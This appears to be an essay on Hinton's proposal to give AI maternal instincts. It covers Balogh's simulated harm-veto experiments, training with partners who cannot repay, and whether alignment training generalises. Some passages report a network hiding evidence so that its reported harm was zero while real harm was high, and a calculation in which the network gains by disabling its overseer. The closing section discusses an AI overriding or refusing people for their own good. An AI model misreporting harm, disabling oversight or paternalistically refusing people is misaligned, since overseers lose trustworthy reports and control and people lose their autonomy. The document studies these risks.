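Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts relies entirely on what the AI cares about and gives up on the usual kinds of control, such as instructions and off switches. A baby controls its mother only because she can't bear to ignore its crying. If she walked away, the baby could do nothing about it. It also matters whom the AI would care for. A ewe accepts only her own lamb, and an AI with similar instincts might protect its owner's family and nobody else.

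Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that developers should hard-wire simple guardrails, such as submission to humans, empathy, and rules like not running people over. According to TechCentral.ie, the philosopher Paul Thagard raised a more basic objection, that human maternal care is tied to chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. On this view, a machine could at best simulate caring, and might stop doing so when its incentives changed.

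Thagard may well be right that a computer cannot feel what a mother feels, but people's safety depends on what the system does when its incentives change. Biology doesn't guarantee that care will survive such a change either. Women with normal hormones have given up newborns when food was short or a husband had left. Oxytocin helps to change an animal's priorities, and Thagard's objection does not rule out something else doing the same in a machine.

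It's also possible that AI systems don't need anything like a mother's feelings. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues against Yudkowsky and Soares that AI systems with quite alien motivations could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. That would protect the people who give the instructions, but it would protect C, the man who can produce nothing, only if one of those people cared about him.

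### A network that brings water

Hinton said in November 2025 that hardly anyone had started work on his proposal. A year later, Balogh tried a version of it in a tiny simulated world (*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, 2026). Balogh reversed Hinton's roles, reasoning that a network has to learn care before it can provide it. A "mother" network supervises a "child" network and then leaves.

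In this world, people sometimes get thirsty and must have water within two steps. The child can bring water, replace it if it is poisoned, or carry on with a task of its own that earns points. Bringing clean water to a thirsty person earns 3 points, as thanks.

Balogh proved that if harm to people affects neither the points a network learns from nor the information it receives, the network will learn exactly the same behaviour when the labels for harm and help are swapped. Concern for people therefore has to come from somewhere else. Thanks are a poor source, because a network that works for thanks worth 3 points will leave people thirsty once its own task earns more than that. This is direct reciprocity, which fails when the other party's repayment is too small. Fines only raise the threshold, to 13 points with a fine of 10 and to 1,003 with a fine of 1,000.

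Balogh therefore used a veto. A separate part of the network scores each action by the worst harm it makes unavoidable, with 1 for no harm, 0.2 for leaving someone thirsty and 0 for poisoning anyone. The network may choose only among actions that score at least 0.5, or among the least harmful ones if none scores that high. It chooses between the remaining actions based on its own points, which are never used to train the harm scores.

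The scores have to account for later consequences. If the water is poisoned and two steps are left, continuing the task hurts nobody yet, but it leaves too little time to replace the water and then bring it.

Balogh compared several versions in 162 starting situations, where the network's own task was worth 60 points. Some of the situations came from a second world, where the harm is saying a harmful word or failing to answer someone.

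| What restricts the network | Situations that ended in avoidable harm | Average points for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 144 | 68.67 |
| A veto on immediate harm only | 18 | 35.52 |
| The learned veto, which looks ahead | 0 | 22.73 |

The network with the learned veto gave up about two thirds of the points it could have earned. Balogh trained three copies from different starting points, and none caused an avoidable harm.

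Further learning can erase this behaviour, so Balogh's method checks each proposed change to the network. If the changed network would no longer get all 48 required judgements right by a safe margin, the method shrinks the change or rejects it. In one run it rejected 72 of 120 changes. Without the check, one copy of the network got as many as 18 of the 48 judgements wrong.

Two other results were worse. In an earlier test, whose criteria Balogh had fixed in advance, one of five copies kept causing avoidable harm because it had learned only from immediate results. The test failed overall, partly because one criterion required less harm than was possible in that world. In another trial, Balogh let a network hide evidence. A copy that had learned from reports of harm hid evidence almost constantly. Its reported harm was zero, but its real harm was 22 times the unavoidable minimum. A copy that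 had learned from what actually happened to people did not hide anything that hurt them.

The method relies on people to define harm and to describe every kind of situation in advance. It fails if two people are thirsty at once or the water can run out, unless someone revises the description. Nobody could list every situation that a real AI system will meet.

Balogh also assumed that the network cannot tamper with its veto. Hinton hopes that a caring AI able to switch off its care would not want to, but Balogh has no general result on whether it would. In a separate calculation about switching off the mother, the child did better by disabling her unless thanks were worth at least 82 per cent as much as its own task. The finished network is closer to LeCun's guardrails than to a mother, since it would still choose its own task if the veto allowed it.

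### Practice with partners who cannot repay

Some people worry that AI systems will learn only reciprocity from cooperating with one another. If every partner in training can repay help, they argue, the systems will stop helping people once people have nothing to return. The proposed remedy is to also train the systems with weak partners who can never repay them.

The first half of the argument is sound. Suppose helping a partner in training uses up 1 point and the partner later returns 3. An agent that helps everyone and an agent that helps only those who can repay both gain 2 points per partner, so training does not favour either one.

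The remedy can backfire. If one partner in ten cannot repay, an agent that helps everyone averages 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7 points, while one that helps only those who can repay averages 1.8. Training on points alone would therefore teach agents to identify partners who cannot repay and not help them.

Developers could give agents a bonus of 2 points for helping partners who cannot return the help. Helping everyone would then be worth 1.9 points and would score highest. But the reward would come from the developers, much as villagers honour a man for feeding an orphan. The agents might learn to care about weak partners, or to help whenever a bonus is likely.

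An experiment could separate these possibilities by training three groups of agents on the same games. In the first group, every partner could repay. In the second and third, a tenth could not, and helping them would earn nothing in the second group and the bonus in the third. After learning that the bonus had ended, all the agents would meet an unfamiliar kind of partner that plainly could not repay. If the worry is right, agents from the first group will give this partner nothing. If the bonus taught concern, agents from the third group will keep helping at a loss, but will help less as the loss grows. If it taught them only to collect bonuses, they will stop helping.

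The researchers should also include a partner who returns help for a hundred rounds and then loses the ability to. Humans would be in that position if AI came to do all their work better than they could. An agent might keep helping such a partner out of habit for a while, so the games would have to last long enough for the habit to fade.

### How far training carries over

Agents that pass this test would still have to behave well outside the games. The most encouraging recent evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, 2026). The researchers trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and the models then almost stopped misbehaving in a test that put them in fictional dilemmas of their own. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training directly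 on cases resembling the test improved scores on that test but not results in separate audits.

This suggests that developers would do better to teach a model why helpless people matter than to reward it for individual kind acts. But in December 2026 Jack Lindsey, writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, reported that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow settings. The effects of training can also wear off. The small Llama model lost its lead on a test of compassion for animals after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

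The change that matters most here is people losing their power over AI, which nobody has been able to test. People can still grade, retrain and delete every model that researchers study, so a model that cares about people and one that defers to whoever has power over it would treat people much the same today. They would differ only once people had lost that power. Researchers can describe such a future to a model and ask what it would do, but it may recognise the test. The way models treat animals and weaker AI systems is better evidence, because the model really is the stronger party there. So far, models' concern for them has varied a good deal with instructions and labels.

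### Being looked after

Hinton's proposal could have drawbacks even if it worked. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned that people who handed their work to machines would gradually lose the knowledge needed to run their civilisation, like passengers on a cruise ship. He calls this enfeeblement. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, argues that people would lose something more important, their capacity to care.

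Rousse treats caring as a set of skills that people keep only by using them. The skills are noticing that something matters, putting it into words, committing without knowing how things will turn out, and making and keeping promises to one another. Software that wrote every difficult letter and arranged every visit would take away the practice. If machines had done the feeding and the night watches for Mohamed Bzeek's foster daughter, she might have been just as comfortable, but he would not have learned what her crying meant.

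Rousse offers no measurements, and people might use the time they save to look after one another better. Researchers could test this by following people who start to rely on AI for such tasks and recording how often they visit sick friends or keep their promises.

Much depends on what kind of carer the AI would be. Rousse cites the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who holds that a good carer supports another person's growing independence instead of aiming at a fixed result. The writer Brian Christian adds that carers often override what a person wants now for that person's own good. Parents do this with toddlers, and their authority ends when the child grows up, but people would never reach that point with a far more capable AI. Many disabled adults have already had to fight for the right to make their own decisions.

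Rousse says that ethical care also requires accountability and freedom from domination. People who could neither repay nor punish an AI could ask it to account for itself, but couldn't make it do so. An AI that cared about their independence would sometimes have to refuse to help them, and they would have to trust its judgement about when to refuse.
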